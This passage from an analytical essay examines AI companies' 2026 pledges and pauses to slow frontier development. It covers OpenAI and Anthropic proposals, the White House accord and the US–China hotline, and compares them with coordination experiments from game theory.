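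OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei on the same day with their own plan, which would limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before moving to the next level. To track progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to the longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare.

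Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that such vague limits would make a voluntary halt hard to sustain. Developers did not halt jointly in 2026, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence, since they also had commercial and legal reasons not to stop together.

### Promises of a slower pace

Over the same months, developers and their employees made many public statements in favour of slowing down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman, hoped the letter would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge could do a lot to help players coordinate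 in an assurance game, but employees can't commit their companies to slowing down.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

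Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei wrote that the others would require coordination. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he considered secret violations a major obstacle to an agreement with China.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His argument assumes that nobody needs a joint agreement if each company deals with its own models. It doesn't cover dangers that a company would accept rather than fall behind, though it would be reasonable if the only dangers came from faults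 that companies can see and have good reason to fix.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that they agreed to further talks. A hotline could help each government learn what had happened after an accident, but it does not oblige either to halt anything. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the Axios article found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

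This looks like Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which players facing an uncertain threshold pledged far more than they paid. But the companies named no amount in most of their 2026 statements, so we can't calculate how much of their pledges they fulfilled. Anthropic did make a specific promise and seems to have acted on it, since Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work.

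Amodei asked Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days and exempts safety work. It describes this and its other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

One explanation is that Anthropic wants others to slow down more than it does itself, like the players who urged their group to buy chips but bought few themselves. Another is that it would accept the full wait if its rivals had to accept it too. The second explanation fits better with Amodei's request for a law that would also bind his own company, an option that Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not have. But the law might hurt some rivals more than it hurts Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing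 that large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. It is not yet clear from the evidence which explanation is right.

Companies that keep a promise to slow down together might also break the law, because competition authorities could treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Even if every developer wanted a joint halt, they might have needed a government's permission first, which players in the laboratory never need.

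### Did rivals respond to one another?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, a player was more likely to make a risky move if the rival had just made one. By the same logic, restraint by one developer should encourage restraint by others.

The developers' statements followed this pattern. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours in September and published his own proposal within hours in November. Their actions are harder to interpret. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It then disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped some training, but it attributed this to its own models' behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure of the July incident did prompt Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests, but Anthropic was reacting to news of an accident rather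 than to a rival's restraint.

Rivals also had little opportunity to respond. In the race experiment, each player saw the other's last move before choosing again. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its August pause when most training had resumed. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was under way, but did not reveal until 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that halted in response and waited for OpenAI to announce its restart would have stayed idle for 22 days after training restarted, twice as long as the pause itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay makes it harder for two firms to trust each other's restraint.

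Google's releases give some reason to doubt that agreement in September led to restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, counts four new versions of Google's leading model between mid-October and 18 November. These came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were not a response to it. Google could also have been slowing work on its next models while releasing ones it had already trained, and it may have been satisfied with its safeguards.

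A delay hurts a developer more when the race is close. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if its rivals carried on at full speed, although Anthropic expects its smaller research projects to make up some of the time.

Anthropic announced this delay more than a month before it was due to end, so its rivals have a chance to match it. By early December, OpenAI had responded by proposing future limits, but had not announced a delay of its own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.
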